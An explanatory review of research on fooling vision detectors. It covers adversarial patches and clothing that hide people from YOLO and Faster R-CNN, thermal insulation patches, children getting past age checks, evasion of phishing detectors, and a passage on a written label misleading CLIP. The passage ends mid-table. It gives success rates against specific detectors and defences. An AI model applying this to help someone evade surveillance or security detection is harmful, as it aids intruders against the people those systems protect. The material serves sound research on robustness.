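Bagley and colleagues designed patches to defeat YOLOv2, an old detector, and also tried them on others. On stored images, their best patch reduced YOLOv2's average precision from 100% to 16%, but the larger and newer YOLOv5x fell only to 78%. A patch of random colours lowered YOLOv5x's score to 88%, so about half of its drop came from covering part of the person. The team then repeated the tests on other detectors with physical patches, but mentions this failure only briefly, writing that the results "were not good enough to be reported".

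The physical results therefore cover only the detector that the patch was designed to defeat. Bagley and colleagues stood life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in a laboratory and displayed each patch on a screen in front of them, with a blank screen and random colours as controls. This made it easy to compare patches fairly, because nothing else in the scene changed. The new patches generally reduced detection scores more than the older design did, though the effect was erratic and tended to shrink as the camera moved from 2 to 9 metres away. The patches failed in most of the difficult cases that the team tried with real people, who moved and turned.

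### Clothes that still work in front of a camera

Some recent attacks on person detectors have stayed much more effective when physically made. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) covered a shirt and trousers with a pattern optimised on a three-dimensional model of a clothed person. During the search, the optimiser shifted the pattern at random to allow for differences in fit.

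Two actors wore the clothes and turned in circles while a camera filmed them. An attack counted as successful in a frame if the detector drew no person box that had a confidence above 0.5 and overlapped well enough with the actor. The attack succeeded against an undefended Faster R-CNN in 96% of frames. A frame with only a badly placed box also counts as a success, although that box might still set off an alarm.

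Zhang and colleagues focused mainly on defences. Some defences blank out suspicious parts of an image, others filter unusual activity inside the network, and adversarial training teaches the detector with examples of attacks. The table gives the share of frames in which each of two sets of clothes succeeded. An optimiser designed one set against the undefended detector alone and the other against three versions at once: the undefended detector, one with adversarial training and one with a filter called feature norm clipping.

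| Defence | Clothes designed against the undefended detector | Clothes designed against three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| Feature norm clipping | 95% | 98% |
| Information distribution defence | 25% | 70% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 28% | 83% |

Adversarial training looks excellent in the first column and poor in the second, because in the second the attacker knew about the defence and designed the clothes to beat it, much as a human tester changes a disguise after seeing it fail. The second set of clothes also defeated seven defences it was not optimised against, so attackers may not need to know exactly which defence a system uses.

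The result is strong for those two people but provides little evidence about others. Both actors were in their twenties and at least 178 centimetres tall, and they stood 4 metres from the camera for the main test. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 128 frames, which amount to far fewer than 128 independent trials.

Digital results were also a poor guide to which defences would hold up. Jedi was the best of the nine against the second set of clothes in simulation but only fifth best in physical tests, where the clothes defeated it in 88% of frames. Zhang and colleagues think it benefited from unrealistic rendering in the simulation. If so, moving from simulation to physical tests can weaken a defence more than it weakens the attack.

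Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, report an attack that lost only a modest part of its effect when it was made into real clothing. They designed the clothing to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted above head height, and filmed people indoors from 3 metres up and outdoors from 5. The confidence of the smallest version of YOLOv5 stayed below 50% in 392 of 525 images of the patterned clothing. That is a success rate of about 75%, compared with about 90% in simulation. The average confidence was 84% for ordinary clothes and 39% for the patterned ones.

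Their tests of different movements included ordinary clothes as a control, in which the detector found people every time. Across ten videos, it found people in the patterned clothes in the following share of cases:

| Movement | Detected in patterned clothes |
|---|---|
| Sneaking | 8% |
| Standing | 9% |
| Running | 16% |
| Turning | 18% |
| Swinging the arms | 29% |
| Walking | 36% |

Huang and colleagues say detection rates were higher for walking and arm-swinging because moving limbs cover the pattern and reveal more of the body's shape. That seems plausible, but running moves the limbs at least as much as walking does, and the detector found runners less than half as often as walkers. With only ten videos, the difference may come from how particular people moved or where they were in the picture.

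This attack probably did better than the Peugeot's camouflage partly because its test was easier. The optimiser had full access to the detector used in the test, whereas Di and colleagues used a pattern made for an older detector and a different car. When Huang and colleagues tried patterns designed for YOLO detectors on Faster R-CNN, the patterns worked on only 4% to 30% of images, even in simulation. An intruder who doesn't know which detector a site uses should therefore expect results well below 75%.

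A pattern can also be made with heat. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put patches of insulating material inside ordinary-looking clothes, where they appear as dark squares to a thermal camera. Against YOLOv9, the clothes had a success rate of 80% indoors and 77% outdoors, compared with 27% and 23% when the patches were placed at random. These rates are presumably per frame, because some of the same researchers worked on Zhang and colleagues' study, which counted success that way.

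The random patches, which serve as a control, suggest that insulation alone hides people about a quarter of the time and that careful placement accounts for the other 54 percentage points. The result also weakens the assumption that adding a thermal camera would stop such attacks, although clothes that defeat a thermal camera but look ordinary in visible light would not fool the colour camera next to it.

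Like the duct tape that failed, Zhu and colleagues' design used an optimiser to place small squares on a person. But the team modelled the body and clothes in three dimensions, and based the model's surface on real thermal photographs taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors. The optimiser could change only the position and angle of each square, so the team could make any design it produced. Thermal images also don't depend on outside light, which removes the shadows that spoiled the tape. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from poor simulation, which attackers can improve.

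Yan and colleagues also report high success rates for a printed patch 24 centimetres square. They made 180 attempts, 20 at each combination of three distances and three angles. Even 20 successes out of 20 would show only that the true rate is probably above 86%. The short distances are a bigger limitation. The camera was 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, which the team treats as near to far range. At 15 metres, a more realistic distance for a security camera, the patch would look a tenth as wide as it did at 1.5 metres.

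### Distance and light

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) varied the viewing conditions more systematically in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They photographed 30 types of printed patch with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and at angles up to 90 degrees to either side. The patches did less harm as the camera moved away, and average precision for detecting people rose from 60% to 85%. They did the most harm within about 30 degrees of head-on.

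This agrees with what Bagley and colleagues found, and with most of Zhang and colleagues' results. Huang and colleagues found the reverse for some detectors. Faster R-CNN became less reliable as a person in their patterned clothes walked from 5 to 30 metres away. Distance weakens the pattern on the clothes, but it also leaves the detector with fewer pixels of the person, and either effect can be the stronger one.

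The findings on light also conflict. Zheng and colleagues report that patches worked less well in brighter light, whereas Di and colleagues report that the car's camouflage worked less well in the evening. Both could be right, because their studies differ in many ways. Zheng and colleagues also had only 540 frames, or 18 for each type of patch, to cover 15 combinations of distance and light as well as several angles.

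Researchers who photograph only the patterned object can easily mistake a detector's ordinary weakness in the dark for the strength of an attack. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, people in one of the patterns went undetected 35% of the time on a sunny day and 67% on a clear night. But people without the pattern also went undetected more often at night, 31% of the time compared with 6% by day. The difference between day and night was therefore 32 points with the pattern and 25 points without it.

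Zheng and colleagues also tested defences under these conditions. Those that worked on stored images generally worked on the photographs too, but one called PAD did much worse than expected. It removed the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them, so the detector still missed those people.

### From a detector to a complete product

A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection, so it may still follow a person whom the detector misses in some frames. Huang and colleagues designed their pattern to cause long runs of missed frames. At a simulated road junction, the longest run for YOLOv2 was typically about 11 frames and never more than about 29. A tracker that waits 60 frames before dropping a person, the setting Jia and colleagues used, would bridge these gaps.

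Other trackers in the simulation did worse. With DeepSORT, which depends on a detector, the longest period in which the tracker lost the person grew from 10 frames in ordinary clothes to 74 in patterned ones. With SiamRPN++, which follows a person by matching their appearance from frame to frame, it grew only from 6 to 8. The same pattern could therefore defeat one product and barely affect another that uses the same detector. Huang and colleagues did not repeat the tracking tests with real people, so the 75% success rate in photographs doesn't show how often someone could cross a guarded area unnoticed.

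Tests on commercial cars gave similar results. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of cars on sale, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the security conference NDSS. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than the team had expected from earlier research.

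One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a stop sign therefore has to work during the whole approach. Memory makes it easier to get the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because the attack only has to succeed briefly.

Makers of camouflage shirts and car wraps sold in 2026 claimed that the patterns confuse cameras. To check this, a buyer would need to know how often a complete system misses a person or car with the pattern and without it.

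## What people do to vision systems in use

Outside tests, the people known to have deceived vision systems have mostly used simple things they already had, such as an eyebrow pencil, a traffic cone or a blurred logo. Their methods are more like the Marines' cardboard box than the patterns researchers make with an optimiser. But these are only the cases that were discovered, and an optimised pattern that worked perfectly might never be noticed.

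### Children and age checks

Many websites began checking the ages of British users in 2025, when new duties under the Online Safety Act came into force. Some checks estimate age from a picture or video of the user's face. The non-profit Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents about the changes, as Farrant (2026) reports in *Children are drawing moustaches on their faces to fool online age checks*. About a third of the children said they had got past an age check.

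The drawn moustaches made the headlines. PC Gamer's *I did catch my son using an eyebrow pencil* takes its title from a parent, who said the age check then verified the boy as 15. Internet Matters' *Are children safer online?*, a summary for parents, makes drawn facial hair sound common by mentioning it alongside fake birthdays as a way the 32% got past age checks.

Drawing on facial hair probably isn't a common way for children to get past age checks. *Response to Internet Matters report*, from the AVP Association, which represents the age-check industry, lists the most common methods as entering a false date of birth (13% of children), using someone else's login (9%), using someone else's device (8%) and using a VPN, which hides the user's location (7%). None of these involves deceiving a camera. Internet Matters confirmed to the association that drawn facial hair had come up only in focus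 groups, so there is no estimate of how many children tried it or how often it worked.

The parent's story is also weak evidence that the moustache made a difference. The software accepted the boy, but nobody seems to have checked what age it would have estimated without the moustache. If it would have estimated 15 anyway, the moustache had no effect. A few attempts with and without it, in the same light, would help to settle this.

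The association blames poor implementation. It argues that a drawn moustache or a video game character should not fool credible liveness detection, and that a system fooled by either would fail certification. This is reasonable for the game character, because a child has to show it to the camera on a screen, much like the fakes in formal spoofing tests. It is less convincing for the moustache, because the boy was a live person showing his own face, and a certificate covers only the tricks that the laboratory tried.

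An executive at Verifymy, which sells age checks, made a similar argument in Biometric Update's *Opinions on UK Online Safety Act emphasize importance of enforcement*. He said such weak checks would almost certainly fail the criteria set by Ofcom, the British regulator. He and the association both have an interest in blaming bad products instead of the technology. Neither identified the system that accepted the boy, so outsiders can't tell whether its maker has fixed the problem. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* offers only early findings on how well age checks work.

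Age checks give children an immediate answer and often another try, which intruders rarely get from a security camera. Suppose software wrongly accepts a 13-year-old in 5% of attempts. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give the child about a 40% chance of getting through. Repeating the same selfie wouldn't achieve this, but a child who keeps changing the light, the pose or the make-up is carrying out a simple black-box attack. The association recommends limiting retries.

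### Cones, tyres and wooden rocket launchers

In July 2023, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel filmed themselves placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless Waymo and Cruise taxis in San Francisco. The cars stopped and stayed where they were. The group was protesting against the expansion of the taxi services, and Waymo called its actions vandalism.

The cones probably did not deceive the software. There really was an object on the bonnet, and stopping was a sensible response, so this was neither a miss nor a false alarm by the detector. The activists exploited the rule for what the car does when something is wrong, and a test of whether the car notices pedestrians would not have examined that rule.

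In the war in Ukraine, it is often unclear whether a trick was aimed at software or people. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones spotted the decoys, but people presumably chose the targets, so the decoys probably fooled people. The car tyres that satellite images showed on the wings of Russian bombers in 2023 are a better candidate for a trick aimed at software. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Her comment explains why the tyres might work, but it doesn't show that any weapon missed a bomber because of them.

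### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The best attempt to count the methods of real attackers concerns phishing web pages, which imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. Some detectors flag a page that looks like, say, PayPal's but has a different address. To get past such a detector, the attacker has to make the page look different enough to confuse the software but similar enough to fool a person.

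In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that security teams therefore give little priority to defences against adversarial attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

A security company then gave them data from its working phishing detector, which used deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector had been unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined 100 of the others more closely, and two of them tried to work out how each page had confused the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reproduce the counts:

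| Apparent method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different visual logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background pattern | 8 |
| Obscured "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one method. A person could make any of these changes in an ordinary image or web editor.

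But Apruzzese and colleagues inferred the attackers' methods from the pages alone. A blurry logo may be an attempt at evasion, or the attacker may have copied a poor image. They attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers couldn't predict, and they acknowledge that they can't prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

It is also unclear how many of the pages got past the company's defences. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues describe the 9,000 pages as cases near the detector's decision boundary that experts had to review. An attack would have failed if an expert then blocked the page. Yuan and colleagues, who included Apruzzese, instead call the pages false negatives, meaning pages the detector missed.

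### A larger sample

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran research detectors on about 451,000 phishing pages reported to an industry clearing house between July 2021 and July 2023. They then inspected 1,000 misses for each of six detectors. For the four that matched logos, between 35% and 76% of these misses involved a visible change, such as a missing logo, a different colour or added text.

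Some of these changes may not have been deliberate. For the detector Phishpedia, the most common visible change was an outdated logo. When the researchers added more versions of the logos to its reference list, its miss rate for brands already on the list fell from 26% to 12% on the same phishing pages. Many of the original misses therefore came from gaps in the list rather than clever attackers.

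In the remaining misses, the logo looked much like the real one. Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may be making subtle changes to stay just below the detection threshold. They note that 190 of 206 such logos scored between 0.6 and 0.83 for similarity on Phishpedia, where the threshold is 0.83. But every miss of this kind has to score below the threshold, and a logo that looks nearly right would probably score not far below it. Compression or resizing could lower the score in the same way as deliberate optimisation.

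The team also compared crude, visible changes with computed ones, using the logos of 110 brands on pages with lookalike web addresses. Phishpedia detected 68% of pages with the original logo, 59% with computed changes and 53% with visible ones. Among the visible changes, rotating the logo barely affected detection, while removing it cut detection to 11%. The researchers apparently used the same computed logos for every detector, so an attack tailored to Phishpedia might have done better. Even so, an attacker without access to the model had little reason to prefer the computed changes.

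People may notice when an attacker removes a logo. Yuan and colleagues showed phishing pages to 470 people in two studies. Participants spotted ordinary phishing pages less easily than the pages that real attackers had used against the company's detector. They knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual, but this applied to both kinds of page. Similarly, a cardboard box that helps an intruder fool a detector may look very odd to a guard watching the same scene.

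### Whether the finding applies to cameras

A web page is an easier target for a computed attack than a camera, because the attacker controls every pixel and doesn't have to worry about printers, shadows or folds in cloth. If attackers seldom use optimisers even on web pages, one might expect them to use optimisers even less often against cameras.

The habits of phishers are a poor guide, though, to what a well-funded attacker would do. A phisher can put up thousands of pages and lose almost nothing when a detector blocks one. Someone who wants to enter a guarded site may get only one attempt and face prison if it fails, so it could be worth working on a pattern for weeks. An army trying to hide its aircraft could put far more resources into one.

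Apruzzese and colleagues expect attackers to choose the working method that takes the fewest resources. They reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three gave a cost in money. They also studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A count of queries would suggest that the winners' attack took fewer resources, but it leaves out the time people spent.

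Later papers on other kinds of detector have mostly repeated or qualified the claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that real attackers use gradients, but adds no survey of its own. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever worked best. This would still be optimisation, even without computing gradients.

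*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) comes closest to a rebuttal. It draws on cases from MITRE's catalogue of attacks in which people evaded real systems. In one, researchers trained a substitute for a commercial email filter and designed their attack on the substitute. Attackers in these cases typically start by finding a way to query the model without limit. A criminal could do this at home by buying the camera the target uses or getting a copy of its software. However, researchers carried out several of the attacks, so the cases show what is possible rather than what criminals usually do.

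### Attacks that nobody notices

The way the company selected phishing pages could have hidden the best attacks. Suppose attackers put up 1,000 pages that evade a detector, 900 with crude changes and 100 with optimised ones. The detector is unsure about half of the crude pages but only 2% of the optimised ones, and it confidently accepts the rest as safe. Experts who review only the uncertain cases would see 450 crude pages and two optimised ones. Optimised pages would make up 10% of the evasions but only 0.4% of those the experts saw.

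The sample was also small. Even if the 100 pages had been chosen at random and the researchers could recognise an optimised page on sight, finding none would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%, or about 270 pages in a set of 9,000.

Ji and colleagues avoided the first problem by taking their pages from outside reports rather than from cases where a detector had low confidence. But somebody still had to notice and report each page. The survey of children avoids this by asking the people who did the deceiving. Burglars are unlikely to answer such a survey, so the bias is harder to remove for security cameras.

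Physical tricks against cameras are probably harder to study than phishing. A phishing page leaves a file that researchers can examine later, while a person whom a camera misses may leave only footage that nobody has a reason to watch, or none at all if the site records only when the detector raises an alarm. Crude tricks are easier to recognise afterwards than subtle ones. A guard who finds a cardboard box in the corridor can guess what happened, but might take a patterned jacket for an ordinary one.

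Optimised patterns could also become more common without attackers learning how to make them. The designer of adversarial clothing may have computed gradients, but buyers don't have to, and the designer can sell the same design many times. This would make such a pattern nearly as easy to use as a cardboard box. However, a poster by Apruzzese and colleagues quotes a comment that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious watermark. Mass-produced shirts would all have the same pattern, so a detector's maker could buy one and train the software to recognise it.

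### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

Some of the most harmful errors happen when nobody is trying to deceive the system. In October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a crumpled crisp packet as a possible gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was holding the packet. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen says about eight police cars arrived and officers pointed guns at him and ordered him to the ground.

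The school district said that its safety team had reviewed the software's false alert and cancelled it, according to Particle.news' *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance*, a summary of press reports. The principal didn't see the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help. Omnilert and the school superintendent defended the system by saying that people verify its alerts.

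The state's inspector general for education investigated the incident and found no bias in the system, the Baltimore news outlet The Banner reports, but called for more training with the technology. The investigation also found that the student's hand movement, not the packet, had looked like a threat. If so, teaching the software what crisp packets look like might not prevent a similar alarm. A useful test would include footage of students eating, using phones and taking things out of their pockets, much as the Home Office's footage includes foxes and rabbits.

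A red team looking only for ways to sneak a gun past the cameras would have no reason to film any of this. If the school lowered the confidence threshold to fix a blind spot the team found, such incidents could become more likely.

Schools can't simply raise the threshold either. In January 2025, a student died in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) reports that the school's AI gun detection system was working but raised no alert before the shooting began. A survivor has since sued. The software may have missed the gun, or no camera may have had a clear view of it.

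## Experiments on why detectors miss things

When software fails to report a gun, as at Antioch High School, the incident rarely shows why. The gun may have been at an odd angle, behind a bag or in poor light. Laboratory experiments can separate these causes. Many of the best-known experiments tested image classifiers, which choose a label for a whole picture and don't have to locate anything in it, so their results apply only partly to detectors.

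### Unfamiliar poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, an early test of the effect of pose, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) made computer models of 30 objects found on roads, such as a school bus and a fire engine. They showed pictures of these models to Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs. In random poses, the classifier named the typical object correctly only 3% of the time. The computer graphics were not the problem, because in ordinary views it named the objects correctly 83% of the time, compared with 77% for real photographs.

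The 3% figure overstates the effect of rotation, because the random poses also changed how far away the objects were and where they appeared in the picture. To separate these factors, a second test started with poses that the classifier got right and changed one thing at a time. Turning an object to a random angle caused an error 69% to 83% of the time, depending on the axis, and changing only its distance did so 81% of the time. For a typical object, the smallest turn that caused an error was about 8 to 10 degrees.

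Alcorn and colleagues also conclude that lighting made little difference, because accuracy for a typical object varied by only 2.3 percentage points between bright, medium and dark scenes. But accuracy was already about 3%, so it had little room to fall. The result is weak evidence that a classifier that works well in good light will also work in the dark.

The detector YOLOv3 mislabelled 75.5% of a set of poses that Inception-v3 had confidently got wrong. Both models are now old, but Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues ran a similar test on newer ones in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), using 51 objects and a choice of two labels for each picture. Five image classifiers averaged nearly 100% on upright objects and 67% on rotated ones, while people scored 99% on the rotated objects. Guessing would score 50%, so 67% is about what a classifier would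 get if it recognised a third of the objects and guessed the rest. The test was somewhat harder on classifiers than on people, because the team picked nearly half of the rotated pictures on the basis that another network had mislabelled them. On the other rotated pictures, the five classifiers averaged 80%.

The team also tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. On rotated objects, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98%, GPT-4o 85% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 63%. Newer versions have replaced all three, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but they show that at least one model had nearly overcome this blind spot by 2024. Others may still have it. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) shows Gemma-3 confusing a person with an animal after a rotation, though it gives only a few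 examples and no error rate.

For security cameras, it matters more whether an unusual pose hides a person. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, tested this for a company whose robots work among crews building solar farms. They rendered 200 construction scenes with the people standing, then again with the same people in the same places but in poses collected from images of real workers. The detector YOLO11s, which they had trained further on construction photographs, found 55% of the 968 people when they stood, and its detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower in the other poses.

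A crouching person is also shorter in the picture, and detectors tend to miss small figures. The team therefore matched the heights of standing and posed figures for 130 people who stood apart from one another. Before this adjustment, the gap between standing and posed figures was 29 points. It was still 18 points when the team shrank the standing figures and 25 when it enlarged the posed ones, so size explains only part of the effect. The detection rate of OWLv2, which detects objects that the user describes in words, fell by 15 points when the pose changed.

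When the team replaced the simulation's original computer-generated people with a new set, all standing, YOLO11s found about 17 percentage points more of them, so the choice of figures mattered as much as the pose. The comparison between poses is still fair because the team used the same figures for both, but the simulated 55% is not an estimate of how many workers a robot would find on a real site.

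Detectors may do badly on crouching people because their training data contains so few. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) states that about 85% of the people in the COCO photographs are upright. In the library that Agarwal and colleagues built, only 2% were kneeling, squatting or bent double. A filter meant to remove unreliable pose estimates made them scarcer, keeping them at between a quarter and two-thirds of the rate for everyone else, depending on how the team identified them. The team had not checked those identifications by hand, but if they are roughly right, a company could collect far more footage of crouching workers and still lose most of it to a similar filter.

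### Covered bodies

The largest recent study of partly hidden people is observational. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on pictures of about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The pictures came with labels for 17 points on each body and whether each was hidden.

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was on average 21 percentage points higher when a point on the lower body was hidden, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. For YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector from 2025, the miss rate was 33 percentage points higher when an ankle was hidden. If the ankle was hidden in about 39% of cases, the average for all the body points, this detector missed roughly 6% of people whose ankle was visible and 39% of people whose ankle was hidden.

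These figures may overstate the effect of hiding the ankles alone, because someone whose ankles are out of sight is often standing behind a parked car, which may hide the knees and hips too. To isolate the effect, a tester could take photographs of fully visible people and cover one part of the body at a time with a patch of the same size. The study is better evidence that detectors differ. For Cascade R-CNN, a detector trained specifically on pedestrians, the miss rate was only about 6 points higher when an ankle was hidden, so covering the legs doesn't have to cause so many misses.

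### Texture and shape

In Ollikka and colleagues' test, the classifiers labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, probably because the stretcher's legs look like matches. Most people recognised it correctly, even those who saw it for only 40 milliseconds. This fits an older theory that networks recognise things by surface detail more than by overall shape.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the theory with 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made the pictures with an algorithm that copies the style of one image onto another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, did so 22% of the time.

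The team then trained ResNet-50 on photographs redone in the style of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture was no longer a useful clue. The share of shape answers rose to 81%. The team also used its networks as part of a detector, Faster R-CNN. With a network trained on both ordinary and restyled photographs, then again on ordinary ones, the detector's mean average precision rose from 70.7% to 75.1%, which the team saw as a benefit of relying on shape. But with the network trained only on restyled photographs, which had given 81% shape answers, the detector reached only 70.6%. The improvement may therefore have come from more varied training pictures rather than from a preference for shape.

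Recent studies question whether the test is reliable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a classifier that gets the shape right in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape score as one that gets 80% and 20%. With all their labels available, convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 named the shape in an average of 4% of the pictures, the texture in 21%, and neither in about 75%.

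The pictures also unfairly favored texture, because the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on restyled pictures did.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of visual information at a time instead of making two kinds conflict. They cut some pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid disrupts an object's overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. In other pictures, they smoothed the texture. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and classifiers kept after each change.

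| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that older networks relied mainly on local shape (the outlines of parts) and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. The first conclusion is weaker because the treatments weren't equally severe. By the team's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so stronger smoothing might have done more damage.

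If local shape matters so much, anything that breaks up a body's outline could cause misses. That would fit Kidd and Spivey's suggestion that reflective strips made the cars' software detect separate segments instead of a person. Nobody has tested this on the cars' detectors, and all the results on texture and shape come from classifiers, except for Geirhos and colleagues' trial of Faster R-CNN.

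### Surroundings, flat pictures and written words

Alcorn and colleagues put their objects on a plain background because earlier research had found that classifiers can sometimes name an object after someone has removed it from the picture. A classifier that does this must be relying on the surroundings. It may score well on a test in which boats are always on water and then fail on a boat in a car park. Accuracy on ordinary photographs can't reveal the problem, because most photographs show things where they belong. To find it, a tester would have to place the same object in several settings and also show each setting without the object.

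Mistaking a flat picture for a real thing is a different problem, because the model may correctly recognise what the picture shows. NIST came closest to isolating the cause by comparing ordinary spoofs with zoomed-in ones, which lacked clues such as the edge of the paper. Mark Rober's painted-wall test included no such comparison.

Written words can also override what an object looks like. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, on an apple. CLIP recognised the apple when it had no label, but classified it as an iPod when the researchers added a paper label reading "iPod". A conventional detector with a fixed list of classes is less likely to make this mistake, because it isn't trained to connect written words with things. A sign that a conventional detector would ignore could mislead a robot or car that relies on a vision-language model.

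### Position and light

Camera position is easy to vary and measure. *Securing CCTV Cameras Against Blind Spots* (2024), the abstract of a talk at the security conference DEF CON, describes a study of five detectors in laboratory, morning, afternoon and night-time light. A longer paper, *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (Shams, Nassi and colleagues, 2025), gives the measurements. A person stood still for a minute in each of the 72 combinations of three distances, eight directions and three camera heights.

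Faster R-CNN's average confidence ranged from 0.55 to 1.0 and tended to fall when the person stood side-on. Light had an inconsistent effect. In the afternoon, Faster R-CNN averaged at least 0.99 in every position, while at night it fell below 0.6 in four. When the person was 10 metres away, YOLOv3 was often more confident at night than in the afternoon. Contrast with the background may matter more than darkness.

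These figures can't be converted into miss rates. At a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.55 still counts as a detection. Shams and colleagues also averaged only the scores of the boxes the detector drew around people, so a frame with no box would not have lowered the average. The paper describes a single person, whose clothes and build may have affected the results.

Street footage from Tokyo and two other places showed similar variation across the picture. The footage is less useful for finding the cause, because crowding and walking direction may also differ from one part of a street to another.

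The weakness for side-on views may be smaller in newer detectors. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested general-purpose versions of YOLOv12 and found that, at a threshold of 0.25, the miss rates for pedestrians seen from the side and from the front were within a percentage point of each other. At 0.75, the miss rate was 3 to 5 points higher for side views than for front views. An operator who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms could therefore reintroduce the problem.

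Conditions that are harmless separately can also disrupt a detector when combined. For *PaniCar* (2025), researchers put emergency lights on the roof of a grey Ford Fiesta and filmed it with a phone from five metres away. The confidence of four detectors stayed high when the lights were off or there was enough daylight, and became unstable only when the lights flashed in the dark. A tester who tried flashing lights only by day and an ordinary car only by night would have missed the problem in all four.

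### How much distribution shift explains

Distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use, is the usual explanation for failures like the Marines' game. Part of it is simple arithmetic. A detector's overall miss rate is

*M* = Σ *q*ᵢ*m*ᵢ

where *q*ᵢ is the share of people in condition *i*, such as standing or crouching, and *m*ᵢ is the miss rate for that condition. Suppose a detector misses 5% of upright people and 60% of crouching ones. If 2% of the people in a test set are crouching, it misses about 6% overall. If half of all intruders crouch, it misses about 33% of intruders, even though the detector is the same.

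The arithmetic doesn't explain why the detector misses 60% of crouching people. The usual explanation is that its training data included too few of them. This is convincing for the somersaulting Marines. In that case, the training data came from six days of walking, and Task & Purpose quotes Phil Root's remark that "a human when walking looks different than a human standing". Anyone who knew this could have predicted before the game that a tumbling person would be hard to detect.

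Distribution shift is a weak explanation on its own because it can fit almost any failure afterwards. Every new picture differs from the training pictures in countless ways, most of them harmless. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, YOLO11s found one set of computer-generated people far more easily than another. It had trained on neither, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the difference.

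To be useful, the explanation has to say in advance which differences will matter. The simplest version predicts that detectors do worst on whatever is rare. Khoshkdahan and colleagues' figures, averaged over eight detectors, allow a rough check:

| Comparison | Which is rarer | Which detectors miss more | Does rarity predict it? |
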